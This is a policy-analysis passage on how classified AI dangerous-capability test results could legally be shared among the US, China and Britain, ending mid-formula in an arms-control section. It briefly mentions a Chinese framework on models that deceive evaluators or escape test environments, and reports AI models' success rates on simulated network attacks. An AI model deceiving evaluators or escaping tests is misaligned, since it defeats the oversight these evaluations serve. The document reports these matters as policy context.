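Suppose CAISI has written a Secret report on the model that can break into power-station software. The report describes a secret attack technique, the developer's unpublished safeguard and the score the testers measured. Two years later, the technique is common knowledge and the agency declassifies the whole report. Declassification ends the report's national security protection, but the developer still has an interest in keeping its safeguard confidential, since it may still use the safeguard in newer products.

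An official who wanted to give the full report to China would have to check who supplied each part. The developer would probably have to consent to the release of details about its safeguard, unless a law authorised disclosure without consent. If a data company wrote the test questions or a cloud provider supplied details of its hardware, they might have to consent too. The official could black out those passages, but the scores would then be less useful to readers, who could not see what was tested.

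The developer has good reasons to refuse to share a safeguard's design. Its competitors include Chinese companies, and it could not easily enforce a promise of secrecy against the Chinese government. Sharing a trade secret without effective protection can also destroy its legal status, so the developer might lose its rights against everyone else by disclosing the secret to one government. Even if it agreed, the developer could not waive export controls and might need a licence to send the design itself.

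The table below assumes that an American agency holds the information and that nobody has published it. Its entries are inferences from the general rules, and a particular contract or agreement could change them. Most of the restraints would no longer apply if the company published the information itself.

| Information | CUI marking | Export controls | Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4 | Testing agreement |
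|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in a training run | Likely, as business information | Unlikely to apply to a total | Likely to protect the developer's figure | Likely to apply if the developer supplied the figure for a test |
| Location and capacity of data centres | Likely for security details | Unlikely for an address, possible for technical designs | Likely for unannounced sites | Unlikely, because testers seldom need this |
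| Existence of an unreleased model | Likely, as business information | Unlikely | Likely until the developer announces it | Very likely |
| Result of a dangerous-capability test | Possible | Unlikely for a score, possible for a working attack | Strong for the company's result, weaker for the government's | Likely |
| Method of a test or safeguard | Likely if the method is a company's | More likely than for any other row | Strong for a company's method, weak for the government's | Likely if the method is a company's |
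| A serious incident | Possible, especially during a criminal investigation | Possible if the report explains how to repeat the attack | Likely for the company's internal details | Depends on whether the company reported it under the agreement |

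## Who can release protected information to a rival state, and how?

If the developer has agreed to a disclosure and no export rule prevents it, but the information is still classified, American officials have two main ways to give it to Beijing. They can declassify it, which ends its secret status for everyone, or they can use foreign disclosure, which lets a chosen government see it while it stays classified. Through foreign disclosure, Chinese officials could lawfully learn a test score that most of the developer's own engineers may not be allowed to know. The President can also direct a disclosure, and a separate statute covers nuclear weapons data.

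### The ordinary route

Under Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2009), an agency may give another agency's classified information to a foreign government if a statute, the order, its implementing directives or the President's direction permits it, or if the originating agency consents. Anyone who sends classified information outside the executive branch must also ensure that it gets equivalent protection there. The order does not distinguish between friendly and hostile countries. The detailed rules come from two separate systems, one for military information and one for intelligence.

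The National Disclosure Policy governs classified military information, meaning information that the Defense Department or its agencies originate or control. The Pentagon gives the full policy only to officials who need it, but the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) contains its main terms. An official may approve a disclosure only if it meets five criteria:

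1. It is consistent with US foreign policy and security objectives concerning the recipient.
2. It is consistent with US military and security objectives.
3. The recipient will give the information substantially the same protection as the United States does.
4. The United States will gain benefits at least equal to the value of the information.
5. The disclosure contains only what its purpose requires.

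A swap of test scores with China could meet some of the directive's criteria. A "specific U.S. national purpose, diplomatic or military" meets the first, and an exchange of information meets the fourth. Sharing only a single score would probably satisfy the fifth.

The third criterion is the main obstacle. Officials judge whether a government intends to protect American secrets partly by whether it has signed a security agreement with the United States, and China has no known agreement of that kind. They judge whether it is able to protect them from embassy reports, CIA assessments and visits by survey teams. The recipient must then accept eight conditions. Among other things, it may not pass the information to a third country without written permission, must report any leak, and must let American security experts visit to review how it protects secrets. An ally can accept these terms as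 routine, but China would have to open its security practices to American officials to receive even one number.

Only the Secretary of Defense, the Deputy Secretary or an interagency body called the National Military Information Disclosure Policy Committee can grant exceptions to the policy. Officials must also get authorisation before they make a proposal that could lead to disclosure. An American negotiator therefore needs approval before offering China a score classified Secret, even if the offer is only meant to start talks.

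### The rules for intelligence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out its own rules in *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*. The 2013 directive became public in 2015, according to Aftergood (2015), in *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence*. The directive favours sharing intelligence when this is lawful and clearly in the national interest. It distinguishes *disclosure*, in which a foreign official sees or hears the intelligence, from *release*, in which the official keeps a copy.

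Approval normally requires a finding that the recipient is likely to protect the intelligence and unlikely to use it against American interests. ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* defines adequate protection much as the Pentagon does. But the intelligence directive also has a provision that suits a rival better. In exceptional cases, officials may share intelligence with a government whose safeguards are likely to be inadequate, if the expected benefits outweigh the damage from a likely leak.

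Testing a recipient's security works well for allies because the main danger is that the ally will leak the secret to someone else. A rival is often the party the government was keeping the secret from. If the NSA has classified an attack technique so that China cannot defend against it, a Chinese promise to store the description safely would not stop China from using it to build a defence.

The American and Chinese governments might both want to keep some AI information away from terrorists, such as a method for getting round a model's biological safeguards. China's ability to protect secrets would then matter a great deal, and American officials might well conclude that it is good. They would still have to judge whether China would use the method itself.

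The intelligence rules also generally prohibit telling a country what American agencies have learned about it, unless it helped to obtain the information or the benefit is "clear and overriding". A warning to China about a dangerous model in a Chinese laboratory would therefore need the approval of the Director of National Intelligence and, where appropriate, referral to the National Security Council, the President's main forum for security policy. Officials also need specific authority to pass on unpublished intelligence about a "US person", a term that covers American companies as well as citizens.

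Adding a new country to a standing intelligence-sharing arrangement takes more work than a single disclosure. Under ODNI's *Procedures for Foreign Disclosure and Release Requiring Interagency Coordination*, the director must approve the addition, the State Department must review its effect on foreign policy, and the agencies must coordinate it with the CIA. After a particular event, however, the director can authorise disclosures outside existing guidance at the National Security Council's direction.

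Quicker rules apply in emergencies. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head disclose classified information to people who would not normally qualify for it, when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The information stays classified, and the agency must promptly tell the originator about the disclosure. ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* covers foreign recipients of intelligence. An AI system attacking hospital networks might justify an emergency disclosure, but a routine exchange of test scores would not.

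### Declassifying the information

Declassifying information removes the need to ask whether China will protect it. The power to declassify belongs mainly to the agency that originated the information. The official who classified it can declassify it if they are still in the same post and still have the necessary authority. So can that official's successor or supervisor, if they have classification authority, and anyone to whom the agency has delegated the power in writing. A tester who marked a score Secret because a classification guide required it cannot remove the marking on their own authority.

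Two officials outside the agency that produced the information can also have it declassified. The Director of National Intelligence can declassify information about intelligence sources, methods or activities after consulting the head of that agency. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office can require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the order, although the agency can appeal to the President.

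Officials must declassify information once it no longer meets the conditions for classification. In exceptional cases, Section 3.1(d) also allows an agency head or senior agency official to declassify information that still meets those conditions, if the official decides that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the likely damage to national security.

The order does not define the public interest or specify whether reassuring a rival counts. An official could reasonably argue that it does, since Americans benefit if the US and China avoid a crisis caused by misjudging each other's AI systems. But the decision is discretionary, and section 3.1(d) gives nobody a right to challenge it in court. Beijing also cannot force the NSA to consider the question by requesting a declassification review, because intelligence agencies do not have to review such requests from foreign governments.

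Criminals and every other government can also read what the agency publishes, so declassification is a reasonable choice for a bare score but a poor one for a working attack. It is also hard to undo. To reclassify publicly released information, an agency must show, among other things, that it can reasonably recover the information without attracting undue attention. It would have little chance of doing that once the information had reached Beijing or the internet.

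### When the President decides

The classification system is based on a presidential order, and section 4.1(i) of that order lists "direction of the President" as a basis for giving classified information to a foreign government. The President can therefore release information without a disclosure committee first finding that the recipient has good security.

President Trump showed how far this authority can reach on May 10, 2017. He met the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, and ambassador, Sergey Kislyak, in the Oval Office and discussed intelligence about an Islamic State plot to use laptops as bombs. An ally had supplied the intelligence, and American agencies had tightly restricted who could see it. The Washington Post reported the disclosure five days later, and the New York Times identified the ally as Israel. The White House at first denied the report, but Trump then claimed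 an "absolute right" to share the information.

An official told Reuters that the disclosure was spontaneous. Trump bypassed the usual process, including the people who check what a detail might reveal. Current and former officials said the Russians could use what he told them to work out which ally had collected the intelligence and how. Officials told ABC News that he had endangered an Israeli spy in Islamic State territory. Those claims came from anonymous sources, and Israel publicly expressed full confidence in its intelligence relationship with the United States. Even so, the episode is a good reason for a President to consult the originating agency before disclosing its information, although he does not need its consent.

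When a President discloses classified information, others cannot necessarily treat it as public. In 2019 Trump posted a classified satellite photograph of an Iranian launch site on Twitter, but the responsible agency did not formally declassify it until three years later. In 2020 he tweeted that he had authorised the "total declassification" of documents about the Russia investigation, but his chief of staff later told a court that Trump had said his tweets were not self-executing declassification orders. If a President told Beijing a classified AI test score in conversation, American officials would need written instructions before they could safely discuss it at the next meeting.

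### Nuclear data

The president has less control over the release of nuclear weapons data, because Congress set the rules for it in the Atomic Energy Act. The Act covers both Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, which mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons and remains classified despite its name.

Under the intelligence directive, officials may give either kind of data to another government only under a formal *agreement for cooperation*, which the Act requires. The Pentagon also handles disclosures of atomic information separately, under its instruction *DoDI 5030.14* (2011). If an American test showed that an AI model could accurately describe a secret feature of a warhead, officials could not send the details to China through the ordinary route for military information or intelligence.

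In 1994, with Russia in mind, Congress amended the Act so that the President could approve exchanges of nuclear weapons data for purposes such as verifying a treaty and accounting for weapons and their materials. The amendment still required an agreement, and talks with Russia on exchanging warhead data stalled. Congress could write a similar provision for AI tests. The existing purposes fit these tests poorly, because a government can test a model for information about nuclear weapons without having a treaty to verify.

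### Originator control

Under *originator control*, the agency that produced a piece of information decides who else may have it. Executive Order 13526 largely reverses this rule within the American government by letting an agency pass classified information to another agency without asking the originator, unless the originator has marked it as requiring permission. ODNI's *ICD 710* sets up the marking system that intelligence agencies use for such restrictions.

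The rule is stricter for releases to foreign governments. Under the intelligence directive, an agency may release another agency's report without asking that agency only if the report's markings allow it, or if the report dates from June 28, 2010 or later and has no restrictive marking. In the second case, a disclosure official must still approve the release. Otherwise, the agency must ask the originator, which should normally reply within seven working days. If the originator refuses, it must give written reasons, and the agency that asked can propose different wording. If the agencies cannot agree, the Director of National Intelligence decides.

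The Pentagon's directive is stricter because it prohibits disclosing information that several departments control unless all of them agree. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA run the classified cyber benchmark together. If they jointly control a score and the directive applies, any one of them could block its release to China. The President could settle a dispute, since all three report to him.

### The ally's consent

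An American President has no such authority over an ally's information. The Pentagon's directive prohibits passing on a foreign government's classified information without that government's express written consent. It also requires every party to agree before anyone discloses "combined" information. ODNI's criteria similarly bar the release of intelligence from another government, or from a joint effort with one, without that government's consent.

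Allies can affect whether the United States releases a document it holds. A court opinion published by FindLaw describes how the US Trade Representative classified a white paper as Confidential, citing an agreement with other governments and harm to foreign relations. Under that agreement, any participating government could block the paper's public release by objecting.

The same problem could arise when allies test an AI model together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in 2024 with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose the NSA and a British agency jointly run a secret cyber test. Britain supplies half the attack tasks, American staff run them, and the two teams agree on a score. If the arrangement requires confidentiality, the result counts as *foreign government information* under Executive Order 13526, even though Americans produced it. The United States could not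 ordinarily give the score to China without British consent.

American officials might calculate a separate score from the American tasks alone. That could work if the score revealed nothing about Britain's contribution or the joint project. But China would receive a less complete result, and Britain might object that anyone who later saw both the American score and the joint one could work out how the model did on the British tasks.

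Joint testing can make a result more credible to outsiders, but it also gives a second government the power to refuse its release. The partners could reduce this problem by agreeing before the test on a few facts that either may give to a third country, such as the model's name, the date and whether the model passed. Britain would be more likely to consent before the test than after an alarming result. If a President ignored Britain's refusal, Britain would have little legal remedy in the United States, but it could withhold its techniques from the next test.

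### The path of one cyber score

Suppose the classified benchmark shows that an unreleased American model can break into 30 per cent of a set of simulated power-station networks. The score is Secret, and the White House wants to give it to Beijing before a meeting on AI. The agencies have published no procedure for this, so the steps below are inferred from the general rules.

1. **The National Security Council staff define the request.** The figure means little unless Chinese officials also know the threshold and something about the tasks, but each addition gives away more. Even the model's name may be revealing. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the review framework should cover only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The staff also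 check the classification guide. The request could stop here if they cannot find a version that is both useful to China and safe to share.

2. **The originating agencies consent.** The NSA, CISA and the Treasury may all have a claim to the score. The White House order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role in the benchmark, but Commerce would have a claim if its own AI testing centre measured the result. If the tasks use a technique from the CIA, that agency must be asked too. Any of them could refuse, leaving the White House to overrule it or drop the request.

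3. **The developer and any allied partner consent.** The developer may have supplied confidential information under a testing agreement, and its objection could raise the problem of the Trade Secrets Act. An ally that helped with the test could refuse for reasons unrelated to China, such as protecting its own sources.

4. **An authorised official considers declassification.** This would normally be someone with declassification authority at the agency that classified the score, acting with the other agencies' agreement. The Director of National Intelligence could decide if the issue was an intelligence source or method. If the official approves, the score no longer needs foreign disclosure and the request goes to step 7. The official might refuse because publication would show criminals which model to steal.

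5. **If the score stays Secret, a foreign-disclosure authority decides.** The NSA belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so lawyers must first settle which rules apply. Under the military rules, China's failure to meet the protection criterion would require an exception from the Secretary of War, the Deputy Secretary or the disclosure committee. Under the intelligence rules, officials would have to invoke the exception for inadequate safeguards and consult the State Department and CIA, among others. ODNI's *Procedures for Interagency Coordination Prior to Foreign Disclosure and Release* adds that an analytic judgement given to a senior foreign official must include any dissenting views, unless all the agencies concerned agree to leave them out. Either process could end with a finding that the benefit does not justify the risk.

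6. **The President resolves a deadlock.** He can direct the disclosure over the objections of his own agencies. He cannot make an ally content with it, and his direction may not settle a developer's claim under the Trade Secrets Act. He could also decide that the score is not worth a public dispute with the NSA if the objections leak.

7. **The State Department delivers the score to a named Chinese official.** The written approval should specify the exact words and whether the official may keep a copy. Diplomats are a safer choice than military officers, because a law passed in 1999 restricts contacts that could expose classified information to the Chinese military. Beijing could still turn the offer down if the score came with conditions on its use, or if accepting it would create pressure to provide a Chinese score in return.

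## How do secrecy rules in China and Britain compare?

A Chinese official would also need permission to share a Chinese test score in response to an American one, and outsiders can see much less of how China grants that permission than of how the United States does. Britain has strict secrecy laws too, but its government testers kept publishing findings about particular models after CAISI paused its reports in June 2026.

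### State secrets in China

China revised its main secrecy statute in February 2024, and the changes took effect that May. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines state secrets as matters that bear on national security and interests and that only a limited group may know for a set period. The subjects include defence, diplomacy, economic development, and science and technology, and the national secrecy administration can add others. Secrets are classified at three levels according to expected harm, much as they are in the United States. Every company and citizen has a duty to guard state secrets, even those who have never signed anything.

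Chinese agencies use official lists to classify information. The lists give each secret's level, maximum duration and permitted readers. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, sets the lists for military matters. 国家保密局's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), the classification rules of China's secrecy bureau, sets out the procedure. Agencies circulate the lists only within a "relevant range", and a list can itself be a state secret.

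Unlike American law, the statute does not require that the government own, produce or control information before classifying it. But the secrecy bureau's rules forbid agencies to classify commercial secrets or anything that is already lawfully public. On paper, a developer's own figure for the computing power behind its model should therefore not be classified. However, "science and technology" is also a category of state secret, and the secrecy authorities decide when something's status is unclear or disputed. The rules also cover unclassified data that becomes sensitive in combination. If combined data reaches a certain precision or scale and no list covers it, the agency must protect it first and then ask the ministry in charge. A national table of data centres could fall under this rule, as it could under the American one.

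Some parts of the Chinese system look easier to use than their American counterparts. Unless special provisions apply, secrecy lasts at most 10, 20 or 30 years, depending on the classification level, and agencies must review their secrets every year. If an agency decides that its work requires publishing a secret, official publication counts as declassification.

NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) compares the old and new Chinese rules for giving secrets privately to a foreign government. The previous version required approval from a central or provincial department and a secrecy agreement with the recipient. The 2024 version requires only that agencies follow "relevant state provisions", so an American diplomat can no longer tell from the statute which office must approve the release of a Chinese test result.

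### Work secrets

Article 64 of the revised law covers *work secrets*. These are matters an agency produces or obtains in doing its job that are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. The agency must protect them under separate rules. Because the definition includes information an agency obtains, a regulator could presumably treat a company's safety filing as a work secret while the company remained free to publish its own copy.

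Lawyers and commentators disagree about how broadly the category of work secrets applies. *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, a post on the blog Geotechnopolit, compares work secrets to controlled unclassified information in the United States and argues that the rules on them mainly bind officials. The term had been in the civil service law since 2005. But the post concedes that the category is ambiguous and that China's investigations of foreign consulting firms give businesses reason to worry. It also notes that the 2023 Anti-Espionage Law requires companies and individuals to keep confidential any anti-espionage work secrets they know, so Chinese legislators have already extended the idea beyond officials once.

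Even the narrow reading restricts exchanges with a rival, because officials would attend the talks and almost anything in a regulator's files could have "some adverse effect" if it reached Washington.

### Chinese AI companies that work for the state

The 2024 changes mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*. A company needs a *secrecy qualification*, roughly equivalent to an American facility clearance, before it can develop or produce weapons or integrate classified computer systems. The agency that hires it must also sign a secrecy agreement with it.

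Suppose a Chinese developer adapts its model to sort sonar recordings on a naval research institute's classified network. The developer would probably need the qualification, because it would be helping to build a classified system. Its engineers in classified posts would have to pass vetting and sign secrecy undertakings. They would also need official approval to leave the country, even to attend a safety workshop in California, whereas a cleared American employee normally only has to report a foreign trip. After leaving their posts, the Chinese engineers would still face limits on travel and new employment for a period.

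The model's error rate on the recordings could be a state secret if it repeated or added detail to something already classified. A Chinese agency can also authorise an organisation doing its secret work to classify specific matters. These organisations appear to include companies, which in the United States can only apply the government's classification decisions.

All of this comes from the legal texts, and neither the statute nor the bureau's rules mention AI models. Very little is public about how the authorities treat private AI developers that supply the military, including how many have the qualification, what their secrecy agreements contain and whether officials have ever stopped a developer from publishing a safety result.

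### Data that companies may not send abroad

A separate statute, the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021, English translation by DigiChina), applies even to companies that hold no state secrets. It defines data as any record of information and creates two protected classes: *important data*, which ministries and regions list in catalogues, and *core data*, which relates to national security or the "lifelines" of the economy. A company must pass a government security assessment before it sends important data abroad. Under rules from March 2024, it can generally treat data as ordinary unless the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that the data is important.

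Whether test scores or model weights count as important data therefore depends on the catalogues. A single score seems unlikely to count. Detailed logs of an attack on a Chinese power company are much more likely to, and American investigators would want those logs most after an incident.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars companies and individuals from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer that gave such data to the FBI without approval could be fined, up to 5 million yuan in serious cases. The article doesn't obviously cover requests from CAISI, the US government's AI standards and testing centre. A Chinese company's lawyers might still advise against replying, because the NSA and other security agencies take part in American testing.

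### What Chinese regulators learn, and what they publish

Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to complete a security assessment and a filing before launch. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that regulators can also examine training data, how that data is labelled, and algorithms. Chinese officials who use these powers could learn things about a model's training that American officials mostly learn only if a developer volunteers them.

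However, these filing rules apply only when a company provides a service to the public. They appear not to cover a model that a company uses only internally or supplies only to the military, and Zhao thinks that releasing a model's weights may not count as providing a service either. He also points out that no independent evaluator has continuing access to a Chinese laboratory during training.

Chinese regulators may know less about dangerous capabilities than their powers suggest. The technical standard behind the assessments mostly covers chatbot output, such as prohibited political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A company could pass the assessment without anyone measuring whether its model can break into a network. The newer AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 discusses models that deceive evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves, but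 Zhao describes it as guidance that creates no enforceable right of access.

China's Data Security Law also requires companies that handle important data to tell regulators what kinds they handle, how much, and what threatens it. Under measures in force since August 20, 2026, these companies must assess the risks every year and authorities can check how they do it, according to Huanqiu's *国家网信办等三部门联合公布《网络数据安全风险评估办法》*, a Chinese news report.

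Only a small part of this becomes public. The internet regulator publishes lists of the generative AI services that have completed filing and the companies behind them, but not the assessments. Some Chinese test results are published separately. In 2025, for example, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published research that tested models for risks in areas including cyberattacks and biology. An American reader could learn something from it about Chinese testers' methods, but not what the regulator concluded about any model.

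### Britain's secrecy laws

"The Official Secrets Acts" used to mean a series of statutes going back to 1911. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older ones, which dealt with spying, and left in force the Official Secrets Act 1989, which deals with leaks.

The 1989 Act makes it a crime for officials and government contractors to disclose, without authority, certain information about security and intelligence, defence, international relations or the fight against crime. For defence and international relations, prosecutors must show that the disclosure did damage or was likely to. A stricter rule applies to members of the intelligence services and to people whom a minister has formally notified that they are subject to it. They commit an offence by disclosing any information about their intelligence work, even if the disclosure is harmless. The maximum sentence is two years in prison,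 and the Act has no public interest defence.

British markings (Official, Secret and Top Secret) are government policy and do not determine whether someone has committed a crime. An engineer could break the law by disclosing an unmarked defence document, and could have a legal defence for disclosing one marked Secret if its release was harmless. In the United States and China, whether a disclosure is a crime depends far more on whether an official has properly classified the information.

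Britain clears contractors much as America does, though a Security Aspects Letter tells the company which parts of the contract are classified. The Official Secrets Act 1989 does not cover tests that a developer runs on its own commercial model, because the developer did not get the results through government work.

The 2023 Act also makes it a crime to pass on a trade secret without authority for a foreign power's benefit, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. A developer can still share its own secrets, since the offence covers only unauthorised disclosure.

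### What Britain's AI Security Institute publishes

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science and technology ministry and tests models that developers give it voluntarily. It publishes like a research group, but its staff are officials covered by the 1989 Act. It also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Anything the institute receives from GCHQ is completely exempt from Britain's freedom of information law.

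The AI Security Institute's work on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, shows how the institute handles its two roles. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published that month, reports that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level tasks that required breaking into a practice system and retrieving a hidden "flag". No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

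They also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The post also disclosed weaknesses in the evidence. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the simulation did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the testers could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial ones.

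In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Anyone, in Beijing or elsewhere, could learn from it that a stronger version existed and roughly how much stronger it was. The post also disclosed the institute's internal estimate from February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Officials had that figure about three months before the public did.

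Neither post includes the commands the model ran, working code for its attacks, a list of what the institute left out, or any indication of whether the institute or GCHQ also ran secret tests. A reader learns how often the model took over the network, but not how to repeat the attack. The institute seems to have found it workable to publish success rates while withholding attack details for a model that its developer considered too dangerous for general release. This is strong evidence against the view that cyber scores must be secret because cyber attacks are.

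Chinese officials may trust these findings more than a developer's own claims, but they may wonder whether a close American ally would publish results that embarrassed Washington.

### Six kinds of information in three countries

The table compares the likely position in each country. Most entries are inferences from the rules, and those for China are the least certain because the detailed lists are not public.

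| Information | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in a training run | Unclassified when the developer holds it, but officials must protect it | A commercial secret, unless the work is for a classified project | Commercial information that officials usually keep confidential |
| Location and capacity of data centres | Single commercial sites are mostly open; a full list could be classified | Single sites may be public; combined data could become a state secret | Planning records are public; military details are protected |
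| Existence of an unreleased model | The developer decides, and testers promise silence | The developer decides, and regulators may not know until it prepares a public launch | The developer usually announces it before the institute reports on it |
| Result of a dangerous-capability test | The cyber benchmark is classified, and reports on particular models have stopped | Regulators do not publish assessments; some research institutes publish tests | The institute publishes scores, attempts and limitations for some models |
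| Method of a test or safeguard | CAISSI publishes general methods | Standards and guidance are public; company methods are commercial secrets | The institute describes its tests but holds back attack details |
| A serious incident | Companies often publish; the government's evidence may be classified | Companies must report data security incidents to regulators; the official findings may be state or work secrets | The institute has published misconduct by models in its own tests; intelligence on attackers is protected |

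### When neither side believes the other's silence

Suppose an American negotiator asks how a leading Chinese model performed on a hacking test, and her counterpart replies that the law forbids him to answer. She cannot check, because the list that would confirm this may itself be a state secret. He would have the same problem if she refused to answer. Executive Order 13526 is public, but the guide used to classify a particular score usually is not, and the White House has withheld even the framework for its voluntary reviews.

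A diplomat who says the law forbids a disclosure can also be right about their own powers but misleading about their government's. An American President can order a disclosure. By law, the Communist Party leads secrecy work in China, so its leadership could presumably find a way to permit one. Each side knows this about the other, and may reasonably take "we are not allowed" to mean "our leaders have chosen not to".

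The Chinese government may also be silent because it doesn't have the answer. If regulators assessed a chatbot's political content and never tested its hacking skills, there is no official score to hide. Americans may find that hard to accept. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, three US agencies including the NSA accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models, probably with "Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the accusation groundless. Officials who think the Chinese state knows what its companies are doing will tend to assume it is hiding information when it has none.

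The imbalance in publication makes a fair exchange harder to define. American developers and the British institute have already published scores, attack reports and accounts of models misbehaving. An American negotiator may want credit for that openness, but China has no reason to give anything in return for what it can already read. She has mostly protected material left to offer, which is the hardest to release. If she released it, critics at home could say that the United States gave up secrets in return for facts that China should have published anyway.

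Chinese officials could point out that several Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights, so American testers can examine the models without asking permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. The most capable American models are closed, and their developers' reports are no substitute for that access. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China regards America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in their AI competition.

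China and Britain are open about different things, so each can sincerely believe it has revealed more than the other. Exchanging the same kind of information would avoid that dispute, but exchanging scores from AI hacking tests, for example, would require China to run a test that its regulators may never have needed.

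## When rivals shared military secrets in the past, what made it possible?

American and Soviet negotiators also struggled to tell whether the other side was silent because of its rules, strategy or ignorance. The two countries still exchanged missile counts and recordings of test flights, and visited each other's weapons plants. Other exchanges failed, including one that both presidents had publicly endorsed.

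### Soviet diplomats who did not know Soviet secrets

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to cap their long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet military kept the details of its weapons from its own diplomats. Early in the talks, a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, reportedly took an American delegate aside and asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet hardware in front of the Soviet civilians.

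At a conference of former Soviet and American officials, Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, said that he and his foreign ministry colleagues had not known their own side's military doctrine (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*). He said that what they knew about nuclear war came from American sources, and that Soviet negotiators never volunteered a figure for their nuclear arms. They waited for the Americans to offer one and then accepted or corrected it.

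Even the names of the weapons were secret. In another transcript, published by the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington, Dobrynin recalls asking the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to let negotiators visit a factory or airfield to see the bombers under discussion. Gromyko refused. Dobrynin never saw the plane that NATO called the Backfire, and he used that name in his telegrams to Moscow because he did not know the Russian one.

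This secrecy made it harder for each side to judge the other's intentions. Harold Brown, US defence secretary in the late 1970s, told the 1994 conference he had worried that in a crisis a Soviet planner might convince the leadership that striking first would be to their advantage. He found the scenario hard to believe but had to plan for it. Dobrynin thought many disputes could have been settled immediately if each side had known that the other did not intend to strike first. That is probably too hopeful. Another participant pointed out that some Americans would have called any such Soviet assurance a lie, though it would at least have started a discussion.

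The SALT II treaty of June 1979 came with an agreed data base. The Soviet Union declared 1,398 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, 950 for submarine missiles and 156 heavy bombers. The United States declared 1,054, 656 and 573. The United States had already counted most of the Soviet launchers by satellite, so it learned little, but it could now hold the Soviet Union to its own figures. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but the practice of declaring numbers continued. In October 1991 a Soviet officer told American officials which 503 missiles his country was taking off alert, type by type, according to the National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of the Consultations* (1991).

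### Recordings of missile tests

A missile on a test flight radios measurements such as its acceleration and fuel use back to its engineers. If these signals, known as telemetry, are not encrypted, a rival state can pick them up and use them to estimate the missile's size and power.

The Americans wanted SALT II to ban encryption outright. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American negotiator calls the compromise of December 1978 a "Catch 22". He thought the Soviet promise not to encrypt data relevant to the treaty's provisions was meaningless, because the Soviets refused to include the provisions that would have made the disputed data relevant.

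The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 went much further. Each side had to broadcast its telemetry, generally without encryption, and give the other side the recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The treaty allowed exceptions for a limited number of flights. START also capped the total weight that each side's missiles could carry, so both governments had a use for the data. Its 2010 successor, New START, had no such cap, and the two sides agreed to exchange telemetry on at most five launches a year.

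START's negotiators also had to protect some secrets for the sake of stability. A missile on a truck is hard to destroy because the other side doesn't know where it is, but this also makes it hard to count. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the two sides agreed that it made no sense to design checks that unduly weakened the missiles' ability to survive an attack. The treaty eventually tied mobile launchers to declared bases but let them disperse, so each side could count the other's launchers without always being able to find them.

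The exchanges under New START depended on political relations. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences paper *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after its February 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

### Why enough transparency can be too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation of why such exchanges are rare. They start with the puzzle of why rivals fail to agree on arms control when an arms race costs both sides money and an agreement could leave them equally safe for less. Fear of cheating does not explain this failure, because a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect its weapons.

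They argue that an inspector looking for banned weapons also sees other things, such as how a base could be attacked. A workable agreement therefore has to reveal enough to make cheating likely to be detected, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a serious military advantage. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two states will not reach an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman set this out in a mathematical model in which one state may arm secretly and the other watches. An agreement that relies only on spies and satellites can hold if

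δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

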